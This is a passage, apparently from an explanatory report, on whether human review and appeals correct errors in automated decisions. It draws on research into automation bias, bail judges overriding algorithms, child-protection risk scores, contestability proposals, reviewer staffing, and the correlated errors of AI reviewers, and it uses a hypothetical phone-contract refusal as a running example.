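The formula also shows that two companies with the same reversal rate can have very different error rates after review. Reviewers in the appeals example change 21.5% of the decisions they see, and about one in six of those changes is a mistake. At another company, half of the appealed decisions might be wrong, and reviewers might correct 40% of those and wrongly reverse 3% of the correct ones. They would also change 21.5% of the decisions, but 31.5% of their final decisions would be wrong, about twice the share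 at the first company.

All this counts every mistake equally. If wrongly leaving someone without a phone does more harm than accepting a customer who doesn't pay, human review can be worthwhile even when it slightly increases the total number of errors.

### Following the machine too much or too little

Automation bias lowers *c* because reviewers accept mistakes they could have caught. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two forms of it. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the system's wrong advice despite evidence against it. An employee who has the lease in front of her but still refuses Ruth because of a red label makes a commission error.

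People can also trust a machine too little, especially after seeing it make mistakes. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. It tends to raise *w*, because reviewers reject correct advice.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on how professionals handle biased advice. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

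The researchers divided the professionals into three groups. One group of 460 decided without AI. Another 474 received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 used a "generic" AI that took both into account and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each applicant's gender and nationality had affected the grade.

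The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Those who decided without AI favoured women, but those who used the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

The professionals picked up the AI's prejudice even though they ignored much of its useful advice. When the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they still chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, whichever version they had. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

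The experiment tested whether people would correct discrimination, but it paid them for choosing productive or trustworthy applicants, so they had little financial reason to correct it. In interviews with 13 of them afterwards, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. That may be realistic, since an employee who reviews appeals at a phone company also works under its rules and targets. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) conclude in their full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, that policymakers should stop assuming that human oversight automatically counteracts AI bias.

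### Does a fluent explanation help?

The AI's explanations in that experiment used plus and minus signs. Newer systems can write a fluent paragraph about each decision, which might help a reviewer find a mistake or lead her to believe there isn't one.

In the first study in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles. They got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, which was either text or a heatmap. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

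Two further studies gave each participant ten questions, four of which the AI had answered wrongly, so *e* was 40%. One used visual puzzles, with written explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other used logic questions from the American law school admission test, with answers and explanations by ChatGPT-5. Both models date from 2025. The researchers measured how often participants replaced a wrong answer with the right one, which is *c*, and how often they kept a correct answer, which gives *w*.

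| Task and what participants saw | Mistakes fixed (*c*) | Correct answers spoiled (*w*) | Final accuracy (AI alone: 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles: answer and AI-written explanation | 16.2% | 15.8% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles: answer and probabilities | 37.5% | 24.2% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions: answer only | 27.5% | 37.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions: answer and expert's explanation | 36.2% | 31.7% | 55.5% |
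| Logic questions: answer and AI-written explanation | 47.5% | 10.8% | 72.5% |

On the visual puzzles, people who read the AI's explanation corrected few of its mistakes and were slightly less accurate than the AI alone, but the differences between the types of support were not statistically significant. On the logic questions, the explanations clearly helped. People who read them were the only group to do noticeably better than the AI, but they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

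Perhaps participants could check a verbal argument step by step but found a description of a visual pattern harder to test. If so, an explanation that mentions an unpaid bill from a particular month would help Ruth's reviewer, who could compare the date with the lease. A smooth paragraph about her "overall risk profile" would not help, because it would contain nothing the reviewer could check.

Even the best result would not justify checking every decision of a very accurate system. If a system was wrong 5% of the time, and people fixed 47.5% of its mistakes but made 10.8% of its correct answers wrong, the error rate would rise to 12.9%. People might overrule such a system less often. They might also fix more of its mistakes if the only options were to accept or refuse, because reversing a wrong refusal always gives the right answer, while someone who rejects a wrong answer to a puzzle must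 still find the right one among several others. The figures are also imprecise because each group had only 20 people.

A company might use a second AI system as the reviewer, as Brazil's law allows. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) covers 4,551 judgements by AI reviewers on compliance tasks where the evidence of any mistake was always visible. It reports that detailed accounts of how the work was done did not make the reviewers miss more errors, but did lead some of them to confidently reject correct work, which raises *w*.

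### When the software is more accurate than the reviewer

Adding a person to an AI system usually helps only if the person is good at the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups' average performance.

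On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

In one set of experiments in the review, the AI was right 73% of the time in each of two tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy on their own and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. They classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy on their own and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

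Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. In October 2026 the same researchers published a review of 1,955 results from 420 papers on experiments with generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

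In the newer review, people gained more from AI that explained its answers, whereas the 2024 review found no significant effect of explanations. The newer finding is only a correlation. AI agents searched for the newer review's papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work. The experiments in both reviews varied so much that the averages are a poor guide to any particular company.

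As software becomes more accurate, reviewers can spoil fewer correct decisions before review adds more errors than it removes. If they fix 60% of the software's errors and it is wrong 5% of the time, that limit is about 3% of its correct decisions. If it is wrong only 1% of the time, the limit is about 0.6%.

A reviewer who is less accurate than the software can still help if she seldom overrides it. Suppose the software gets 5% of decisions wrong, and she changes a decision only when she has a document that contradicts the file. If she fixes 20% of the mistakes and spoils 0.5% of the correct decisions, errors fall from 5% to about 4.5%. A document such as a dated lease may be a very good reason to override accurate software, even though her general impression of an applicant is not.

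### What happened when judges overrode an algorithm

Some of the best field evidence on overrides comes from US bail judges, although it predates 2025 and involves simple scoring tools. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial, based on their risk of missing a court date or being arrested again. The judges overrode 18% of its recommendations.

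A judge who releases fewer people will usually see less misconduct, even if she is bad at judging risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. They couldn't observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, they could estimate it from the results of judges who released nearly everyone.

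The judges' overrides of the algorithm increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random.

Both groups of judges had similar years of experience and used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence.

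These judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. Because they hardly heard from defendants, the results do not show that hearing from the affected person is useless. An appeal is supposed to give the reviewer information that such a written report leaves out.

Public pressure didn't make the judges better at using the algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed more of the algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but misconduct rates changed little. A company that threatens its reviewers with more scrutiny might get them to agree with the software more often without making better decisions.

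In *Man and Machine*, a review of the research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions. They also found limited evidence on when overriding a tool improves a decision.

### What a reviewer knows that the software doesn't

Child protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, are the best-known example of people resisting a machine's mistakes. In August 2016 the county began using a tool that gave each report of possible abuse or neglect a risk score from 1 to 20. Staff used the score to help decide whether to investigate. A technical fault then made the tool show some wrong scores.

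De-Arteaga and colleagues examined 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only around 30% of the others. Staff had apparently noticed that something was wrong. Of the families investigated in this score range, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

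Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. The tool marked the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close them without investigating. They investigated 66% of all the cases it marked and 57% of those it marked by mistake, so they overrode the tool somewhat more often when it was wrong.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they could hear the original allegation and open the county's records, which still contained the correct information. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers could not test these explanations separately. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, and even a correct score is only a prediction.

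*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a newer trial in another American child protection agency, with a sample of 4,681. The trial randomly assigned whether a team of social workers could consult a risk score when deciding which families to investigate. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could consult the score than in the control group, although the teams investigated about as many families overall.

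The workers did not choose whom to investigate by score alone. Their notes suggest that the tool freed them to discuss things it could not take into account, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers and the algorithm together probably did better than the algorithm would have alone. This comparison matters most for human review, but it is less certain than the fall in injuries because, for legal and practical reasons, the algorithm did not decide alone for any group of families.

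Extra information is less useful when the question is about the future. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out that when a model is uncertain about a credit application and passes it to a human, the human can't predict any better than the model whether the applicant will repay. Researchers at HIIG, a German institute that studies the internet and society, are more optimistic. They argue from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases.

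Which view is right may depend on why the case is ambiguous. Ruth's reviewer can find out whether an old debt belongs to Ruth, so the reviewer may correct the software even if it is generally better at predicting who will pay. She has no such advantage with a 19-year-old who has no credit history, unless he can show her something like two years of rent payments. Without new evidence, she can only make a second prediction, which will probably be less accurate than the software's.

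### Do human oversight rules protect bad systems?

Ben Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and official documents. Some restricted decisions made entirely by software, some required that officials be free to override it, and others required "meaningful" oversight.

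Green argues that none of these approaches reliably works. Firms and agencies can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a token human reviewer. Officials who are free to override an algorithm usually do so badly. Those who demand meaningful oversight typically assume officials will understand the algorithm and weigh its advice against other evidence. But research Green cites found that automation bias persisted after training, and that explanations could make people trust wrong answers more.

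Second, he argues that when such rules fail, they reassure the public that a faulty system is safe to use and move the blame from the leaders who chose it to the employee who approved its output. One of his examples is a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to guard against errors in the score, although research suggested that judges often override such scores in harsh and racially biased ways.

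Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that any human oversight works, before the public approves it. He thinks the agency should improve or stop using a system that needs frequent overrides.

Green also criticises the right to human intervention after a decision, which is the kind of review Ruth can request, because it puts the burden on people already harmed, many of whom don't know about the right or can't use it. That objection fits Medicare Advantage, where people appeal only a small share of denials. He also expects reviewers to make poor decisions in most settings, because people are bad at judging algorithms.

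The child protection studies are the main evidence against that last point. Workers in both places had information the tool lacked, and in Allegheny County they corrected some of its mistakes. Green knew of the Allegheny research and treated it as an exception. The later trial by Grimon and Mills makes the Allegheny result harder to dismiss as a single lucky case. The 10% of judges who did better than the algorithm also seem to have used extra information well.

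These studies weaken Green's claim that human reviewers seldom help, particularly when someone appeals with new evidence. They are much weaker evidence against his point about blame. Suppose a phone company knows that its software often confuses current and previous tenants. It could leave the fault unfixed and point to its appeals team whenever anyone complained. Even if the reviewers decided every appeal correctly, tenants who were wrongly refused and didn't appeal would still have no phone contract.

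### From the laboratory to an appeals desk

None of these studies observed reviewers handling customers' appeals at a firm. In most experiments, participants review a series of cases with no hint of which ones the machine got wrong. A reviewer of appeals knows that somebody objects to the decision, and often why. She may also receive a document that the software never had. This information should help her correct more mistakes than participants do in experiments.

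Medicare Advantage insurers reverse a high share of the denials that are appealed, which suggests that reviewers do not simply defer to the first decision. However, the figures also include denials made without AI.

The laboratory results are probably a better guide when the reviewer has only the information the software used. If Ruth writes only "I have always paid my bills" in her appeal, an employee who opens the same credit file will find the same unpaid debt. The employee is then in much the same position as the participants who had to decide whether to believe an AI's answer to a puzzle.

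People also rely more on a machine when they are short of time or the task is complex, according to research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues. The Allegheny workers had time to look at the records and had experience deciding without a score. A company that has used automated credit checks for ten years may have few employees who ever learned to assess an application themselves.

An employee may also follow the software to protect herself. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied bail cases in which only some judges' decisions came with an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The results are consistent with the idea that a recommendation changes how much blame a judge risks for a decision. At a phone company, an employee who upholds a refusal can point to the score if anyone questions her,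 but if she overturns it and the customer doesn't pay, the loss may look like her fault.

The feedback the employee gets on her decisions could make this worse. The company finds out within months if she accepts someone who stops paying, but it rarely learns that a customer she refused would have paid. Over time, she may become stricter even if most of her refusals are wrong.

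## What makes a review able to change the outcome?

Reviewers correct more of an AI system's mistakes when they have information the system lacked, and the time and authority to act on it. Whether they have these depends on how the firm designs its appeals process.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five ways a challenge can fail. The person may get no reason for the decision, or one she can't check. She may have nowhere to appeal, or the reviewers may have no standards for deciding when an appeal should succeed. Finally, she may win and the firm may still correct nothing. Ruth's appeal could fail in any of these ways.

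### From the refusal to the appeal

Ruth first needs to know that the company has made a decision about her. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, McConnell writes that Meta disables billions of accounts a year, often without explaining why. McConnell is a member of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. In its first case about a whole account, the board upheld Meta's decision to disable the Instagram account of a user who had threatened a journalist. But it recommended that platforms tell users promptly which rule they broke, what the penalty is, how to appeal and whether AI played a part. Users should still be able to follow their case after losing the account. For a phone company, that means sending notice of a suspension by email or post, not by text to the suspended number.

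The reasons have to be specific enough for Ruth to answer, such as "an unpaid bill from March 2023".

She then needs a way to submit her lease, and the reviewer has to be able to open it. Courthouse News reports that Appeals Centre Europe, the dispute body for social media users, overturned 52% of the post removals it could examine. In one case, Facebook had removed a Czech photographer's nude picture, and a reviewer would have to look at it to discover that the nipples were blurred to comply with Meta's policy.

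Where possible, the firm should pause the harm while it reviews the decision. There is little to pause when a company refuses a contract, though it could hold the advertised price for Ruth. A disconnection is easier to postpone. Firms also need milder measures to use in the meantime. The Oversight Board criticised Meta for having no penalty on Instagram between restricting live broadcasts and permanently disabling an account.

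### Making the second decision

Someone other than the original decision-maker should handle the appeal, because people tend to defend their own decisions. But a new reviewer who rereads the same file will probably reach the same answer. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) describes appeals by sellers on a large online marketplace, where a second reviewer re-examines cases the first has rejected. It reports that second reviewers often reverse a rejection because they have made additional checks, such as confirming that an invoice is genuine, not because they reason better about the same evidence. Ruth's reviewer should therefore be able to contact the credit agency or ask Ruth for another document.

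The company could also hide the software's score until the reviewer has recorded a provisional answer. She would still know that the company refused Ruth, since Ruth is appealing, but she would have to form a view of the lease before seeing the score of 560. The visual-puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues provides some indirect evidence that this would help. Participants answered before they saw the AI's answer. When the two differed, the least confident people switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time and the most confident 35.9%. The experiment had only 27 participants, and because everyone answered first, it doesn't show that the order made a difference. Confident people can also be wrong. A provisional answer probably helps most when the reviewer has a document to base it on.

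The reviewer also needs authority to accept Ruth without anyone else's approval. A company worried about losses could limit this authority to contracts below a certain value and require a second signature above it.

She should then write down her reasons, whichever way she decides. If the company required reasons only for overrides, agreeing with the software would be less work. Sargeant and colleagues think that requiring reasons in both cases is probably the strongest safeguard against rubber-stamping, though they say researchers still need to study which kinds of record improve decisions. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of online moderation, suggests using AI to point reviewers to the relevant policy clauses and to catch vague reasons before users receive them.

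A deadline is more useful if the firm faces a consequence for missing it. For example, a rule could require a company that has not decided within five working days to offer Ruth the contract with a refundable deposit until it decides.

Finally, the firm should look for similar cases. If Ruth's refusal came from matching debts to addresses instead of names, other tenants have probably had the same problem. Suppose the firm searches 60,000 recent refusals and finds 600 in which the name on a debt differs from the applicant's. Some of those applicants may have changed their names, but staff could check all 600 cases without waiting for the applicants to appeal.

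### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) propose giving customers more than an explanation. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, they argue that the usual explanations reveal too little to justify overturning a decision. Suppose a customer learns that a higher income would have lowered her score. This strange result suggests that the model is wrong about someone with a file like hers, but it could still be right about her.

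They ask instead what should persuade a firm by its own standards. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that a customer will pay, given her true data *x*, and suppose the company wants to accept everyone for whom this is above a threshold *τ*. In practice it has only an estimated probability, *p̂*, and the data on file, *x̃*. By its own standard, a refusal is a mistake when

*p̂*(*x̃*) ≤ *τ* but *p*(*x*) > *τ*

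One way to show this is to prove that the data are wrong. Ruth can do this with her lease, which shows that the debt isn't hers. Without the debt, her score rises from 560 to 680, above the company's threshold of 600. Unless the company distrusts its own scoring system, it has no good reason to keep refusing her.

Another way is to show that equally accurate models give different answers about the same person. Developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, so a company could have ended up with many other models that are just as accurate overall. Suppose 70 of 100 such models would reject a 19-year-old with almost no credit history and 30 would accept him. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong about him, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. That is a reason for a person to review his case, though it doesn't show that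 the company should accept him.

This test would not help Ruth, because all 100 models would use the same wrong file and might all refuse her. The calculation assumes that the data are correct, so a company should check the file before it treats agreement among models as reassuring.

A customer can also submit relevant facts that the model didn't use, such as the 19-year-old's two years of rent payments. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra information never increases the expected number of mistakes made by a predictor that uses it perfectly, but a real reviewer may give the rent payments too much weight. The company also has no model that includes them, so the customer has to persuade someone that they matter.

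Training 100 models to answer one complaint would be expensive, although a company could train them once and use them for every appeal. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that their proposals could be costly and expose trade secrets, but reply that if a firm can't give people the means to challenge a decision, perhaps it should not automate it. They also argue that the GDPR already gives people a right to this kind of evidence. That seems optimistic for rival models, since the CJEU's Dun & Bradstreet ruling was about explaining the procedure the firm had actually applied.

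### Testing a decision with changed inputs

Stewart would let customers examine the software themselves. Within 30 days of a refusal, Ruth could request access to the version that refused her, change details of her application up to 50 times and see how her score moved. She would not see the model's inner workings.

Some results would give her grounds for an appeal:

- A change turns a refusal into an acceptance.
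- A change moves her ranking by more than 15 percentile points, or by more than 5 if she is close to the threshold.
- At least three changes fit a known pattern of discrimination.

The firm would then have to justify the difference, but would not automatically have to reverse the decision. Stewart gives the example of Maria, a 58-year-old whom a hiring system rejects with a score of 0.42. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71, above the pass mark of 0.60. The employer would have to explain why the year matters.

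If Ruth removed the unpaid bill, she would pass. But her phone company could easily justify the different result, because people with unpaid bills are presumably less likely to pay. The test works best for details that should not affect the result, such as a name. Ruth would learn that the bill decided her case, but she would still need the lease to show that the bill isn't hers. The test might have helped Mr P more, because Vodafone refused him without giving a reason.

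Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal cases about algorithms, of which 120 had ended. Claimants who got access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109 cases, and those who did not won 1 of 11. Stewart acknowledges that these figures are weak evidence that access causes success. People with strong cases may find it easier to obtain evidence, and lawyers may turn away people who have no evidence. One researcher classified all the cases and counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which makes access hard to separate from the strength of the case.

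Criminals might also use the tests to learn how to pass a fraud check. Stewart would therefore let only licensed representatives test fraud systems. Firms could cheat by making the software behave better in tests than with real customers, so regulators would have to run unannounced checks.

### Enough to start a review, or enough to win it

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) also want people to be able to query the model repeatedly, but they worry that most won't know what to test. A model might favour white men even if changing only a person's race, or only their sex, makes no difference. To find this bias, someone has to change both at once. Six yes-or-no details give 63 possible combinations of changes, which is more than Stewart's 50 queries. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers could help people choose what to test, which would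 make the system more expensive.

Their most useful idea for a phone company is to distinguish how much evidence a customer needs to start a review (the triggering standard) from how much she needs to have the decision changed (the overturn standard). For Ruth, writing "That debt isn't mine. I moved in after it was due" should be enough to start a review, and sending the lease should be enough to have the decision changed.

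A company that uses the same standard for starting a review and for overturning a decision will make one of two mistakes. If it demands the lease before anyone opens her case, it may turn away customers who are right but don't know which document to send. If it accepts her message as proof, anyone can get rid of a debt by denying it. A low standard for starting a review lets reviewers see more of the software's mistakes, and a higher standard for overturning a decision makes them less likely to reverse correct ones.

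Huang and Grote also point out that explanations are an inefficient way to find wrong data. It is much easier to show people the record and ask whether it is correct. Before refusing Ruth, the company could ask her, "Our records show an unpaid bill from March 2023. Is it yours?" She would say no and upload her lease, and might never need to appeal. Some people would lie or overlook a mistake, so the company would still have to check their answers. It should also avoid showing Ruth the previous tenant's name. Even so, of these suggestions, this one would probably help her most for the least money.

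### Sending uncertain cases to people

A company can have the software pass uncertain cases to staff instead of waiting for appeals. One measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a yes-or-no prediction is 0 when the model gives one outcome a 100% chance and 1 when it gives each outcome a 50% chance. If the company refers every case with an entropy of at least 0.88, staff will review applicants whose estimated chance of paying is between about 30% and 70%.

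This saves time compared with reviewing everyone, but the software can be uncertain about some groups more often than others. Models tend to be less certain about people poorly represented in lending data, according to research reviewed by Sargeant and colleagues. Suppose 8,000 applicants come from a group with long credit histories and 2,000 from a group with short ones. If the software is uncertain about 10% of the first group and 30% of the second, it refers 800 people from the first and 600 from the second. The smaller group makes up 20% of applicants but 43% of the queue, so its members will more often have to wait for an answer, and that answer will more often depend on which employee reviews the application.

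Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways a UK company can handle such cases. It can withhold the uncertain prediction and let the employee decide unaided, or show the prediction with a yellow warning flag. They consider the flag legally safer because it keeps everyone in the same process, while withholding predictions sends more people from some groups through a slower and less consistent one. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that particularly disadvantages a protected group is unlawful unless the company can justify it as proportionate.

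It is unclear whether flags lead to better decisions. An employee might treat a flag as a reason to refuse someone the software would have accepted. Sargeant and colleagues warn that lenders' overrides often favour people who are already advantaged, but they cite a study of bail judges, which is weak evidence about lenders. A company could also try to reduce the imbalance by making its model's estimates more accurate for each group or by using different thresholds for referral.

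Selective review can't replace appeals, because the software may be quite certain about a case like Ruth's.

### How many reviewers a company needs

Suppose the company refuses 10,000 applications a month, and 8% of those customers appeal. At 25 minutes each, the 800 appeals take 333 hours. If a full-time reviewer has 130 hours a month for cases after leave, training and meetings, the company needs fewer than three reviewers to handle the appeals, compared with 32 to review every refusal.

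| What staff review each month | Cases | Hours | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals, if 8% of customers appeal | 800 | 333 | 2.6 |
| Those appeals and 200 refusals nobody appealed | 1,000 | 417 | 3.2 |
| Appeals, if 16% of customers appeal | 1,600 | 667 | 5.1 |
| Every refusal | 10,000 | 4,167 | 32.1 |

A company with this many applicants can probably afford three reviewers, so the cost of reviewing every refusal is a weak justification for reviewing appeals badly.

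The 8% is an assumption, and clearer notices and an easier form would presumably raise it. Stewart estimates that Americans dispute about 8 million credit records a year, equal to 4% of the 200 million people who use credit. But that figure covers everyone with credit, not just people a lender has refused.

Even a small shortage of reviewers creates a growing backlog. Two reviewers could handle 624 of the 800 appeals each month, so after six months 1,056 cases would be waiting, about seven weeks' work. The company would then be under pressure to cut the 25 minutes allowed for each appeal. Half an employee could deal with all 800 in five minutes each, but that is hardly enough time to read a lease.

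### Could a second AI do the reviewing?

The obvious advantage of an AI reviewer is speed. According to Search Engine Land's *Google Ads boosts accuracy in advertiser account suspensions*, Google says it now resolves 99% of advertisers' appeals within 24 hours and has cut wrongful suspensions by more than 80%. Google credits its Gemini AI, clearer policies and better appeal procedures. These are the company's own figures, and the speed of its decisions doesn't show whether they are correct. If Google counts a suspension as wrongful only when an appeal succeeds, rejecting more appeals would also lower the number of wrongful suspensions.

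AI can also be more consistent than people. *APRES* (2026) compares AI committees that assess research papers with human committees from experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Two human committees judging the same papers disagreed on 25.9% of them in 2014 and 23% in 2021, and the AI committees disagreed less. Consistency helps Ruth only if the reviewer is right, because a reviewer that always ignores leases is also consistent.

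Du and colleagues, two of whom are at Amazon, ran the most relevant test. Their system reviews sellers' appeals that a first human reviewer has rejected. A standard language model agreed with human experts 70.8% of the time. Agreement rose to 87.5% when the model had to identify which checks someone had carried out and could request more information if a necessary check was missing. It rose to 95.8% when the system could also consult past cases, and was 96.3% in actual use.

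A system that can ask for information would suit Ruth, since it could request proof of when she moved in. But these percentages measure agreement with experts, who may themselves reject honest sellers. Du and colleagues also report that the system never wrongly approved an appeal. That protects the company from fraudsters, but we still don't know how many honest sellers the system turned away.

Meta says it uses an AI system for enforcement only after the system has consistently done better than current methods. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, the company says it compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. Phone companies could test AI on old appeals in the same way before letting it decide new ones.

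Using one AI system to review another's decisions has a serious weakness, because AI systems often make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three leading models from different companies judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.56.

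Suppose the first system makes 800 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, and an equally accurate AI reviews every decision. If their errors were independent, the second would repeat only 64 of the mistakes. With a correlation of 0.56, it would repeat about 476, or 60%.

More AI reviewers don't help much. If *n* reviewers have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much information as

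*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. For the three models this is 1.4. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine mostly older models from seven developers on whether one sentence followed from another. With a correlation of 0.39, they were worth only 2.2 independent reviewers. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. On the same measure, human annotators were worth between four and six independent reviewers.

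These tasks are unlike a credit appeal. A phone company's first decision may also come from a simple scorecard, which could make different mistakes from a language model. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared few errors with smaller, less accurate ones. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI judge and found that their errors were correlated, so using one to check the other brought little improvement. A company would have to measure how much the errors overlap on its own cases. If both systems use only Ruth's credit file, they may both refuse her, however different they are.

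The law also limits what an AI reviewer can do. In the EU and the UK, a customer who has a right to human intervention can insist on a person, while Brazil's law would allow a second automated review. A company could combine AI and human review by letting the AI accept clear appeals at once and sending all the others to staff. If the AI accepted 300 of the 800 appeals, the remaining 500 would take staff 208 hours, the work of 1.6 reviewers. Ruth might get her contract within minutes, and no customer would lose an appeal unless a person had considered it. The company would have to make sure staff didn't treat every case the AI sent them as a likely refusal.

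### What a firm should measure

Overrides are easy to count, but the count doesn't separate correct overrides from wrong ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, divides people's responses into four groups: following correct advice, following wrong advice, overriding wrong advice and overriding correct advice. A company that classified its reviewers' decisions this way could tell a careful reviewer from one who disagrees with the software at random.

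The company needs to know which decisions were right. Experienced staff could decide a sample of cases again without seeing the score or the first reviewer's answer. The company could also accept a small random sample of people it would normally refuse and see how many pay. This would cost some money in unpaid bills but provide information the company doesn't usually get.

The time spent on each case shows whether the reviewer could have read the evidence, but an average does not. If half the cases take 2 minutes and half take 48, the average is 25 minutes, even though half the customers have had almost no review. Sargeant and colleagues recommend also logging the model's uncertainty, whether the reviewer saw a warning, and whether and why she agreed with the prediction.

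Reversal rates by group can reveal problems that the overall rate does not show, as long as the company counts refusals as well as appeals. In this invented example, reviewers treat both groups' appeals alike.

| | Refusals | Appeals | Reversals | Reversal rate | Share of all refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers aged 30 or over | 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 40% | 4% |
| Customers under 30 | 1,000 | 30 | 12 | 40% | 1.2% |

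Younger customers get far fewer refusals corrected because they seldom appeal. The software may make fewer mistakes about them, or they may not know they can object. Collecting data to compare customers by ethnicity or health is harder because privacy law restricts how companies use it.

To find out which explanation is right, the company has to audit a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed, such as the 200 a month in the staffing example. Auditors should contact some of the customers, because they may not be able to spot an error like the one in Ruth's file from the file alone.

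The company can also test its reviewers by adding invented appeals with known answers to their queue. Some should contain a mistake that a document reveals, and others should pair a correct refusal with a persuasive but irrelevant letter. The company can then measure how many mistakes the reviewers correct and how many sound decisions they overturn.

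## Do these safeguards make decisions fairer and more reasonable?

A review can make a decision fairer in one way and less fair in another, because hearing a person out, treating similar cases alike and getting the result right are different aims.

Suppose Ruth's father, who has dementia, goes missing one afternoon, and she rings 150 hospitals, hotels and taxi firms. Most of the calls last less than a minute. Her phone company records them accurately, but its fraud software has learned that numbers making many short calls to strangers usually belong to spammers, so it disconnects hers. The same day, it disconnects a courier who made just as many short calls to people expecting parcels, but only Ruth appeals.

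| How the company responds | Does it hear Ruth? | Does she get her number back? | Does it treat her and the courier alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee listens to her but upholds the disconnection | Yes | No | Yes |
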